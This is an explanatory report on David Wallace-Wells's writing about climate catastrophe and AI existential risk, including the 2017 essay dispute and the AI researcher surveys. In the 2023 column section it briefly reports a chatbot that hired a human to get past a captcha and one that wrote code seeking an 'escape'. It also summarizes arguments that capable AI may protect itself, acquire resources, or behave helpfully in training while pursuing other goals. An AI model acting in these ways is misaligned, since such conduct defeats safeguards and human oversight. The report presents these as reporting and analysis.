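# David Wallace-Wells on artificial intelligence and climate change as catastrophic risks

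## From climate alarm to a New York Times column, 2017–2022

David Wallace-Wells (born 1982) is an American journalist who writes for The New York Times about climate change, technology and the near future. He became widely known in 2017 for "The Uninhabitable Earth", a magazine essay about the worst that global warming could do, and published a book of the same title in 2019. He has also covered artificial intelligence since March 2023, when he wrote a column about AI builders who fear their own technology. Some people in the field regard AI as an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The title of his climate essay suggested a danger on the same scale, and scientists spent much of July 2017 arguing over whether the evidence supported it.

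Wallace-Wells has a degree in history, not science. He joined New York magazine as literary editor in 2011 and became features director in 2016 and deputy editor in 2017, according to the biography in Nantucket Book Festival's *David Wallace-Wells*. He was not an environmentalist. In *A Familiar Disaster* (2026), an interview with the climate advocate Adrienne Buller, he said he came to the subject around 2016 through "a speculative interest in the shape of the future", and that new climate research had suddenly made that future look bleaker.

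### How the essay worked

*New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth" on July 9, 2017. It was about 7,300 words long and drew more than 2.5 million readers within days, a record for the magazine, according to Sierra Club's *Fear Factor*, a defense of the essay published the same month.

Wallace-Wells examined how each possible harm (heat, hunger, disease, bad air, war, dying oceans) would unfold at high levels of warming. On heat, he wrote that at 2°C above preindustrial temperatures, Karachi and Kolkata would become close to uninhabitable. At 4°C, an ordinary summer would resemble Europe's in 2003, when extreme heat killed up to 2,000 people a day. At 6°C, any summer labor would become impossible in the lower Mississippi Valley. On food, he used a rule of thumb that staple grain yields fall 10 percent for each degree of warming. By that estimate, five degrees would leave half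 as much grain for a population that might be 50 percent larger.

He told readers that these were a picture of where the planet was heading "absent aggressive action", not predictions. He dwelt on the bad end because he thought people misread forecasts. A climate projection is a range of possible outcomes, with half of them on either side of the median. Wallace-Wells told Sierra Club that the public had a fair idea of 2 to 2.5 degrees of warming but mistook that median for the worst case, and so ignored half the possibilities. In another interview that week, he said that if there was a one percent chance that we had set off a chain reaction that could end the human race, the public ought to know.

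### The scientists' objections

Sixteen scientists reviewed the essay for *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017), which the fact-checking organization Science Feedback published under the name Climate Feedback. The essay received a credibility rating of "low", and most reviewers tagged it as alarmist, imprecise and misleading.

Their broadest complaint was that the essay gave no probabilities. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist in Los Angeles, thought it accurately described some of the most dire consequences of unabated warming but gave readers no way to judge how likely they were. Alexis Berg of Harvard sympathized with the attention to extreme cases but found the piece misleading without at least a rough discussion of the odds. Wallace-Wells's disclaimer about predictions only partly addresses this complaint. He told readers that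 the outcomes depended on human choices, but a reader who finished the passage on six degrees still could not tell whether the chance of that much warming was one in three or one in a thousand.

Other objections were narrower, and some led to corrections. The essay cited satellite data as proof that the planet had warmed since 1998 more than twice as fast as researchers had believed. Michael Mann, a climatologist then at Penn State and the essay's most prominent critic, replied that researchers had merely fixed one satellite record that used to show less warming than the others. Carl Mears, who works at the company that produces that record, confirmed the arithmetic but did not endorse the impression it gave. The corrected trend was about 2.6 times the old one if measured from January 1998, which was unusually hot, but about 1.6 times if measured from a year later. New York rewrote the sentence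 to concede that the underlying story was "considerably less alarming than the headlines". The magazine also changed a claim that temperatures can shift ten degrees or more in a decade to five degrees within thirteen years, after Berg pointed out that the evidence he knew of for such jumps came from Greenland, not the whole globe.

Methane was the most consequential error, because it gave the essay something like a runaway mechanism. Wallace-Wells had written that Arctic permafrost holds twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, "all of it scheduled to be released", partly as methane, with 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Mann answered that the science did not support a "planet-melting methane bomb". Charles Koven of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory explained that most old permafrost carbon would probably escape as carbon dioxide. He also objected to the figure of 86 because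 it compares equal weights of the two gases rather than equal amounts of carbon. A molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 2.75 times as much as a molecule of methane, so for the same amount of carbon, methane has about 31 times the warming power. The methane passage does not appear among the edits that Science Feedback listed in July. On November 30, 2017, Wallace-Wells said he would leave methane release out if he were writing the piece again, during a public debate with Mann that NYU's Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute billed as *The ‘Doomed Earth’ Controversy* (2017).

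Wallace-Wells had better sources on food, though he stretched them. David Battisti of the University of Washington, whose research the essay cited, noted that the yield figures came from controlled field sites and described local warming with everything else held constant. Berg had seen no study that projected a 50 percent fall in world grain. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office expected regional winners and losers and called the heading "The end of food" hyperbole. Wallace-Wells generally answered factual criticism by pointing to an annotated edition of the essay, introduced on July 14, which included his sources and interviews (Wallace-Wells 2017). The annotations showed that he had a source for the 10 percent rule, but not that the rule could be extrapolated to the whole planet.

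Several scientists agreed with him on the larger point. David Archer of the University of Chicago listed inaccuracies in the essay but thought its overall thrust was not "wildly misleading", and Benjamin Horton of the Earth Observatory of Singapore found that most of its statements were based on peer-reviewed work. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton, who appeared with Wallace-Wells on WNYC's *We're Maybe, Probably, Mostly Doomed* (2017), saw educational value in talking about extreme cases. Swain himself observed that the climate is more likely to turn out worse than expected than better, which supports Wallace-Wells's decision to write about extreme outcomes. But as Victor Venema of the University of Bonn remarked, the essay's inaccuracies tended to exaggerate the danger, which random carelessness would not explain.

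### The defense of fear

Mann also thought the essay fed "a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness", and he argued in The Washington Post that fear drives people away from a problem. He was objecting to alarmism, which means stressing the worst plausible outcomes to provoke action. Critics use the word to mean exaggeration, but Wallace-Wells accepted it as a fair description of himself.

The evidence on fear was more mixed than Mann acknowledged. Sierra Club's defense of the essay cited public health campaigns against smoking and drunk driving, where frightening messages have worked, mostly when they came with specific instructions on what to do. Warnings without such instructions tend to fail, so it is useful to check whether Wallace-Wells's next work offered any.

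In February 2019, as his book came out, Wallace-Wells (2019) argued in *Time to Panic*, a New York Times essay, that fear might be the only thing that could save humanity from climate change. He considered complacency more dangerous than panic. According to a hostile reply, Reason's *It's 'Time to Panic' Over Climate Change, Asserts New York Times Op-Ed*, he described the Green New Deal, a proposed American program of public investment in clean energy, as "what the beginning of a solution looks like". He told the broadcaster PBS, in remarks that Resilience republished, that the United Nations was calling for mobilization on the scale of World War II, and that "we didn't fight that war out of hope or optimism."

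Two weeks before "Time to Panic", New York ran an essay of his with a seemingly opposite message. It was titled "The Cautious Case for Climate Optimism" online and *The Far-Out Case For Climate Optimism (From A Climate Alarmist)* in print (Wallace-Wells, 2019). He opened by saying that the time to act had not run out and never would. In his view, global warming has no single threshold between safety and ruin. It gets worse for as long as people emit greenhouse gases, and they can always make it less bad by stopping, though he thought a comfortable future would probably also need giant machines to pull carbon from the air. The two essays are more compatible than their titles suggest, because if every fraction of a degree counts, even a frightened reader has something worth doing. This is the best answer he gave to the charge that alarm paralyzes people.

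Undark (2019) published a critique contrasting Wallace-Wells's essay with the speeches of Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager whose school strike had grown into an international movement. The critique argued that her fear was personal and immediate, while his would mainly interest the intelligentsia. Wallace-Wells later gave the protest movement much of the credit for changing climate politics. This report has no evidence that separates the effect of his writing from that of her speeches.

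He has since become less sure of the strategy. In January 2025 fires killed dozens of people in Los Angeles and destroyed thousands of homes, some of them in one of the city's richest neighborhoods. The disaster was close to what an alarmist might have imagined would wake people up, but no large protest followed. Surveys meanwhile showed about as much public concern about climate as ever. He told Buller it was "an open question" how much raising the alarm could still achieve.

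### The 2022 revision

In March 2022 the New York Times Company announced that it had hired Wallace-Wells. *Wallace-Wells to cover climate change and more for the NY Times* (Ahmed, 2022) reported that he would write a weekly newsletter for Times Opinion on "climate change, technology, the future of the planet and related matters" and join The New York Times Magazine as a staff writer. He had spent the previous two years mostly on the pandemic. His view of the climate had already begun to shift. He told The Ideaspace, in discussing "After Alarmism", an essay from his time at *New York* magazine, that the landscape used to look "tilted against decarbonization" and now tilted toward it.

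Wallace-Wells fully revised his view in October 2022 in "Beyond Catastrophe", a long article for the magazine. He explained its numbers in two radio interviews. On WNYC's *David Wallace-Wells on the 'New Climate Reality'*, he said that scientists had once expected 4 to 5 degrees of warming this century under business as usual but now expected 2 to 3, compared with the 1.2 or 1.3 that had already occurred. His own guess was 2 to 2.5.

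He gave several reasons in Fresh Air's *A new climate reality is taking shape as renewables become widespread* (2022). Solar power had become 85 to 90 percent cheaper since 2010, and battery prices had fallen similarly. Governments responsible for about 90 percent of the world's emissions had promised to reach zero around mid-century, though few were doing enough to get there. Assumptions about coal had also changed. Many energy modelers had expected the developing world to industrialize as China had, so that by 2100 people would burn about five times as much coal as in 2000. One expert he interviewed thought that correcting this assumption alone explained about half of the improvement.

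The good news came partly from real progress, which nobody could have counted on, and partly from the discovery that the frightening scenarios had assumed an unlikely amount of coal. A discussion of probabilities in the 2017 essay, of the kind Berg had asked for, might have revealed that sooner. Wallace-Wells also gave differing accounts of the starting point. In 2017 he told Sierra Club that 2 to 2.5 degrees was the median outcome, which readers wrongly took for the worst. In 2022 he said 4 to 5 degrees had been conventional wisdom five years earlier. The two statements can both be true if the higher figure assumed no new climate policy and the lower one assumed some, but then *expected* warming fell by less than the radio version suggests.

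Wallace-Wells still called himself an alarmist. "I'm still alarmed, I think, even at 2 degrees of warming," he told WBUR (2022). While forecasts of warming came down, researchers had been raising their estimates of the harm at each level of warming, and he thought poor countries near the equator would bear most of it. He now described the future as "post-normal and sub-apocalyptic".

### Damage, collapse and extinction

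Wallace-Wells told WNYC that a world 2 to 3 degrees warmer would suffer dramatically, but not to the point of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Much of the 2017 dispute came from confusing that suffering with extinction or collapse.

Severe damage means that very large numbers of people die, lose their homes or go hungry while states, markets and schools carry on. Wallace-Wells compares this to air pollution, which by the estimate he uses kills about 10 million people a year. That is probably more than climate change will kill in any year, yet most people treat it as part of normal life. Collapse means that governments, trade and food supply break down across much of the world. A writer who predicts collapse needs evidence about how societies fail under strain, as well as about heat and crops. Survivors might rebuild, so a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if the loss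 is permanent. Extinction requires something that kills everyone, including rich people in cool places, and regional disasters do not add up to that.

Runaway warming was the obvious way for climate change to cause human extinction, but the scientists who reviewed the essay rejected it. Betts said a runaway greenhouse effect on Earth was not a plausible threat. Swain knew of no plausible scenario in which the planet became truly uninhabitable, despite the essay's title, although Christopher Colose of NASA's Goddard Institute thought patches of the tropics could become so beyond 4 or 5 degrees of warming. Wallace-Wells came to agree about the runaway case, with "genuine relief", according to The Irish Times' *Climate science is evolving and showcasing human cost more*. This left no mechanism for the one percent chance of ending the human race that he had offered in 2017 as a reason to frighten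 people, but the case for severe damage did not depend on runaway warming. Much of the public had not distinguished severe damage from extinction. Physics Today described a commentary by Oren Cass, a critic of the essay, that cited a finding that 39 percent of Americans saw at least even odds of global warming making humans extinct.

Warnings about AI often begin with human extinction. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary, or superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The fear is that people could permanently lose control of such a system. Battisti could check Wallace-Wells's claims about grain against field trials, but no superintelligence existed to test in 2022, so a journalist deciding how worried to be had to rely much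 more on what the people building AI believed.

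## The March 2023 column on builders who fear their own technology

Wallace-Wells took up those beliefs in "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us", a column that The New York Times published on March 27, 2023. ChatGPT had been available for four months, and people were trading stories about chatbots that behaved strangely. Carmona (2023) mentions two of these stories in a Spanish summary of the column. In one, a chatbot hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. In the other, a chatbot wrote Python code to look for an "escape".

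Wallace-Wells thought people were frightening themselves, since the chatbots had only followed human instructions in both cases. He compared the panic to what the Victorian critic John Ruskin called the "pathetic fallacy", the habit of giving human feelings to things that have none, as when a poet calls the sea cruel.

That may explain why the stories spread, but it does not answer the more careful people who worry about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has written that the main concern "is not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked AI researchers about the passage containing this line. Russell argues that nobody knows how to write down everything people value, so a very capable system will pursue a goal that leaves something out. It will also tend to protect itself and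 acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Because Russell worries about software that does exactly what someone asked, it is weak reassurance that a system was only following instructions.

Wallace-Wells also described the fears of two people who were much more worried than he was. One was Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist who thinks humans have a record of destroying their intellectual rivals. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, a February 2023 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel wrote that nine human species were alive 300,000 years ago and only ours remains. He believed our ancestors almost certainly killed the others, though he allowed that they may have outcompeted them instead, and he accused AI companies of creating a new rival for profit. The analogy assumes AI systems would compete with us as Neanderthals did. Neanderthals needed the same food and land as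 our ancestors, whereas an AI system's goals depend on how people train it.

The other was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. By Carmona's account, Yudkowsky thought that nobody could stop AI development and that people might not live to see what came next. In a passage quoted by the magazine Arc, he and Nate Soares argue that most of the things a mind could want leave no room for happy, healthy people. An AI system might behave helpfully in training and still want something else, much as humans ate well in the environment they evolved in and then invented junk food. The word "most" is the weak point, because companies do not pick an AI system's preferences at random. The argument therefore depends on how badly training misses its target, which nobody could measure for a superintelligence in 2023.

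The column's most memorable evidence was a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies." Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* dates the remark to just months before Altman cofounded OpenAI. Carmona's summary calls it somewhat frivolous, but Altman has also called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build it. The proposal also cites Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. The column's title fairly described at least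 these two builders.

### Why people build what they fear

Wallace-Wells asked, as his fellow Times columnist Ezra Klein had, why anyone would keep working on something they thought might kill them. His answer was that expert opinion contains some mild millenarianism, the belief that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it. He thought that theology and myth lay behind much of what the experts said, and that catastrophic thinking is part of human culture.

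Wallace-Wells was right about the religious style. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* discusses the fear of superintelligence alongside a list of dates on which people have expected the apocalypse. In The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and compared it to the Nicene Creed. Andreessen wants AI to advance faster, so the religious style is not limited to people who fear the technology.

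But a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, and Klein's question has more ordinary answers. Hoel guessed that Altman expects AI to bring such large benefits that the gamble seems worth taking. He compared this to the bets of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, except that everyone would bear the loss. Altman's remark about great companies suggests that he may simply want to build one.

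Wallace-Wells gave a more political explanation in Democracy Now!'s *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Us & Who Is Building It* (June 9, 2023). He said there was "a little bit of a bait and switch" when executives talked to Congress about AI seizing the nuclear arsenal, a danger almost too abstract to regulate, instead of bias, disinformation or inequality. He also said that many of these executives wanted to believe they were living in a "theological story". The two explanations fit together poorly, because an executive who sincerely expects the end of the world is not staging a diversion, although the company might benefit from the distraction either way.

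Later that year, Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) argued that the media treat a few companies and figures as speaking for far more people than they do. Only a large survey of AI researchers can show how widely they share the fear.

### The AI researcher surveys

According to Carmona, the column reported that 10 percent of experts think AI will wipe out or displace humanity and that 33 percent think it will make the world worse. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, lists the column among the notable citations of its 2022 survey. But the group asked each researcher how likely a catastrophe was, and a researcher who answers 10 percent does not expect one to happen.

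For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They received 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17 percent. They told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

For the main question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would someday exist. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more, while 25 percent put it at zero. On average,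 respondents gave another 17 percent to "on balance bad", bringing the total for bad outcomes to 31 percent. The column's 33 percent may come from this total.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that 559 people answered this question in 2022. The 48 percent therefore amounts to about 270 people, or 6 percent of those AI Impacts contacted. Smaller, randomly chosen groups answered questions specifically about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

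Journalists often failed to make these distinctions. A New York Times passage from the same month, reposted as *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), used the image of boarding an airplane after half of its engineers had said it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. The passage referred to over 700 researchers but used the wording of the extinction questions, which only 311 of them had answered.

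In the fall of 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues, 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 contacted.

| What respondents estimated | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2023 answers | 2023 median | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
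| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | not asked | | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians barely changed, but on the main question the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. Anyone who quoted only the 2022 figure after January 2024 was using the more alarming survey.

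An obvious objection is that worried people are more likely to fill in a survey about AI. A self-selected audience can give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the median attendee put the risk between 40 and 60 percent on a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Her team wrote to every author it could reach, paid respondents, and kept any mention of risk out of the invitation. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5 percent. I find this fairly convincing evidence that committed doomsayers did not produce the result, and it counts against millenarianism as an explanation. It also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

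The numbers may measure nothing except mood. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, yet the group asked about loss of control gave the higher median in both years. In 2022 this might have been noise, since each group had only about 150 people. But the much larger 2023 groups showed the same pattern, which suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster seem more likely. The same respondents expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

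Other groups gave lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records of general prediction, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, against 3 percent for AI experts. In a related experiment, college graduates lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers that much. She considers the wording of the extinction questions a more serious weakness, because they also cover "disempowerment" and nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to extinction.

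The median also obscures how widely the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 percent of their 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10 percent, probably because they had absorbed published surveys and similar writing, in which case their agreement adds no new evidence.

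The surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously. Grace regards that as their main use, and thinks they justify studying the danger more carefully but not relying on the exact numbers. The surveys cannot establish that the risk is 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 25.

### Climate risk and AI risk

Carmona reports that Wallace-Wells considered climate change and the consequences of Covid-19 better-founded dangers than AI, but warned that underrating the fears about AI could make things worse. The summary ends with the judgment that the attention to AI is premature and distracts from catastrophes already under way. This judgment may be Carmona's own, although it resembles what Wallace-Wells said on Democracy Now! that June. By contrast, the veteran climate campaigner McKibben treated AI as a related peril in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient--Even Lovely*,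 where he took a day off from "fretting about the thermometer" to discuss it.

Wallace-Wells was clearly right about the quality of the evidence. Thermometers had recorded more than a degree of warming by 2023, and climate models rest on physics that scientists can test against past temperatures. The models also need guesses about human behavior, but other researchers can find and correct the bad ones, as they did with coal. A researcher who told AI Impacts "5 percent" had no superintelligence to observe and no formula for estimating danger from computing power. The airplane comparison is flawed for the same reason, since aircraft engineers have crash records and test flights.

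However, a well-founded danger is not necessarily a larger one, and the research that makes climate damage credible also puts limits on how severe it could be. If Wallace-Wells meant that climate change was a better-founded *existential* risk, he was contradicting what he had said about extinction five months earlier.

The best reply to his comparison is that a risk without a track record may still be large. No species can have a record of its own extinction, so requiring one would rule out every extinction risk in advance. Missing evidence makes an estimate less certain without lowering it. Wallace-Wells reasoned this way himself in 2017, when he thought a one percent chance of extinction was enough to justify alarm about climate change. With eight billion people alive, a one percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, eight times the annual toll he uses for air pollution.

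Hoel made a version of this reply in his February essay. He argued that someone in 1970 who was fully convinced of the danger of climate change, but had no workable plan to stop it, would still have been right to become an activist. The comparison makes the case for AI activism look somewhat stronger than it is, because by 1970 scientists already understood how carbon dioxide traps heat and had measured its rise for more than a decade. The reply is also too broad on its own, since anyone can invent an apocalypse and assign it a one percent chance. It needs a plausible mechanism, which Russell's argument supplies, and researchers can test at least parts of that argument as AI systems improve.

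By June 2023 Wallace-Wells sounded more dismissive than he does in Carmona's summary of the column. He told Democracy Now! that he saw "a search engine that makes mistakes all the time" and no structural reason for that to change. He conceded that these tools were nothing like the full scope of what might exist in 10 or 15 years, which somewhat weakens his point. He preferred to worry about present harms, and his later columns treated AI as a more everyday problem.

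He also wanted governments to treat AI as a political problem rather than a technological one, as he thought they should treat climate change. He had a good case on climate, because by his estimate people already had the tools to eliminate perhaps 70 or 80 percent of carbon emissions but lacked the will to use them. AI researchers did not think they had comparable tools for controlling a superintelligence. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents called the problem Russell describes harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

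## Ordinary technology and the investment boom, 2024–2025

By July 2024, when Wallace-Wells wrote *How Long Will A.I.’s ‘Slop’ Era Last?*, he was treating the fear of AI as past, recalling "the season of A.I. doom" in the spring of 2023. He cited a Barclays analyst's warning that investment in AI might be three times as large as the expected returns. Another analyst, writing for the venture capital firm Sequoia, put the shortfall in profits at several hundred billion dollars a year. Wallace-Wells himself complained about "slop", the unreliable filler that chatbots were spreading across the internet, such as Google's machine-written advice to add glue to pizza sauce.

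He had higher hopes for machine-learning tools built for narrower jobs. KoBold Metals had just announced the largest copper discovery in a decade, made with the help of software that combined underground particle measurements, radar images and century-old mining reports. Similar tools had helped make solar cells and batteries cheaper and better. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had effectively solved the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, and dozens of drugs developed partly with AI were in clinical trials. Some of these benefits were still uncertain. Most drugs that enter trials never reach patients, and Wallace-Wells wrote that machine learning "may" make the electricity grid up to 40 percent more efficient.

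He doubted that companies could fix chatbots by "scaling", or training larger models on more data with more computing power. He thought the next rounds of training might be very expensive and bring diminishing returns, and that it might be impossible to stop chatbots from making things up. A year later he also doubted that superintelligence was imminent.

### The end of the prophetic phase

On August 20, 2025, The New York Times published Wallace-Wells's "A.I. May Be Just Kind of Ordinary", which went to newsletter subscribers as *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025). He began with the surveys in which AI researchers estimated a 10 percent chance of extinction, then said "the vibes are pretty different" now. He wrote that AI hype was passing out of its "prophetic phase into something more quotidian", a pattern he also saw in nuclear proliferation, climate change, pandemic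 risk and other "charismatic megatraumas".

Wallace-Wells did not define "charismatic megatrauma", but the phrase plays on "charismatic megafauna", the conservationists' term for pandas, whales and other large animals that attract more sympathy than smaller species do. It presumably means a danger so large and vivid that it dominates the public imagination. In his account, people first talk about such a danger as the end of the world and later learn to live alongside it. His own writing on climate had followed that path, from "The Uninhabitable Earth" to a future he called "sub-apocalyptic".

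The comparison describes how public fear changes, but it is a poor guide to the danger. Wallace-Wells grew less gloomy about the climate because the forecasts had improved. People worry less about nuclear war than they did in 1962, yet thousands of warheads remain. The public can lose interest in a danger whether or not anyone has reduced it, so the column's argument depends on his evidence about the technology.

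### Slow adoption and slow improvement

That evidence supports two separate claims, which Wallace-Wells treated as one. The first is that AI will take a long time to change society however good it gets, and the second is that it was improving less than its builders had promised.

The case for slow change came mainly from *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). The two Princeton-affiliated computer scientists see AI as a powerful general-purpose tool that people can keep under control. They offered this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. That September, they explained the mechanism more fully in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), arguing that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. A developer has to improve a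 model and then build a product around it. Users then have to learn what the product is good for, and finally organizations and laws have to change. The last two steps make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, and a more capable model does little to speed them up. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

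Wallace-Wells cited others who made similar points. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote of a "human bottleneck". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed talk of AGI and proposed economic growth as a better measure of progress. Wallace-Wells summarized Nadella's message as "Wake me up when that hits 10 percent globally", which would be about three times the usual rate. Growth is a reasonable test of whether AI has transformed the economy but a bad test of whether AI is dangerous, because a system could escape human control without first raising incomes.

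For the claim about slow improvement, he drew on the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had described a "scaling paradox" in January 2025. Language models were making impressive gains, but each further gain required so many more resources that the returns looked much less impressive. As an illustration, if a model's error rate fell by 3.4 percent with each doubling of computing power, halving the error rate would take 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computing power.

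GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seemed to confirm the problem. Altman had promoted it with what Wallace-Wells described as the menace of a rising Death Star, but the reviews were "overwhelmingly underwhelming". *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, written two weeks after the release, called it marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. Altman told CNBC that AGI was not "a superuseful term", and he now expected steady progress without a sudden leap.

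Narayanan and Kapoor found it "strange" that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By their reasoning, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their view. This also applies to Wallace-Wells, though they did not direct it at him and listed his column among their press coverage. He presented GPT-5's reception and the normal-technology essay as signs of the same shift, but a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

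### How much a normal technology can change

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have large effects. Wallace-Wells likewise noted that the Industrial Revolution and the internet are normal to us now, "having utterly changed the world." Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI's social effects three to five years ahead were "anyone's guess", and pointed out that AI companions and chatbot-related delusions had already surprised most observers.

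A definition that broad is hard to refute, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. Their claims about safety are more specific. They think that controlling advanced AI does not look particularly hard, and that people can do it without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

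Scott Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff to superintelligence, disputed the prediction about forecasting. He argued that evolution never selected our ancestors for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the tools people use, and that enormous amounts of calculation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true.

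That does not show the essay is wrong. A stronger argument for the critics is that how fast a technology spreads does not determine how far it eventually develops. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, but those motors did not help design better ones. A technology that contributes to its own improvement could spread just as gradually and still become something unprecedented. Comparisons with electricity cannot settle whether AI will do that.

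### The boom and the bubble

Wallace-Wells followed his case for normality with a list of things that already felt "pretty abnormal", most of them about money:

- AI-associated companies accounted for as much as 60 percent of recent growth in the stock market.
- Capital spending on AI had passed the level of the telecom boom and was, "by some estimates", starting to approach that of the railroads.
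- Construction related to chip production was absorbing more money than all other American manufacturing construction combined.
- Spending on building data centers would probably soon exceed spending on building offices.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The one about offices was a forecast. "AI-associated" is a loose category, since the largest technology companies also earn money from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. Wallace-Wells did not say whether his railroad comparison used dollars or shares of the economy, which matters because the nineteenth-century economy was much smaller. Together, the figures still show an extraordinary concentration of investment. He quoted the economist Alex Tabarrok's remark that America was building houses for AI faster than houses for humans.

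He also reported that more than half of Americans had used AI tools and that a third used them every day. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such numbers because they show little about how people use the tools. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen from 11 to 12 percent.

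Altman conceded in August 2025 that AI was in a bubble. He expected huge losses for some investors and large benefits for everyone else, as with the railroads and the internet. Wallace-Wells found this plausible, since tracks and cables remain after a bubble bursts and others can buy them cheaply and use them. He recalled that economists had once called the internet a dud and that Amazon's claim to be an "everything store" had once sounded preposterous. He could imagine AI disappointing its investors and still helping to develop drugs, manage the grid and detect new pandemics. However, AI chips become obsolete within years, while railroads last for generations, so an AI crash might leave behind less useful equipment.

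He ended by saying that the past year should perhaps reassure people that "we're not about to sleepwalk into an encounter with Skynet", the murderous computer system of the *Terminator* films. But he cautioned that it should not make them confident "that we have all that clear an idea of what's coming next."

### What he claimed and what he reported

Wallace-Wells spent much of the column reporting prevailing opinion. He called the normal-technology view "an emergent conventional wisdom" and took the scaling paradox, the growth test and the bubble from other people. In his own voice, he said that the promised AI future was "both farther off and already here", that panic about job losses "might be baseless", and that even a normal technology could be immensely disruptive and useful. The newsletter's subtitle made a stronger claim than he did, that AI "probably won't remake" the world.

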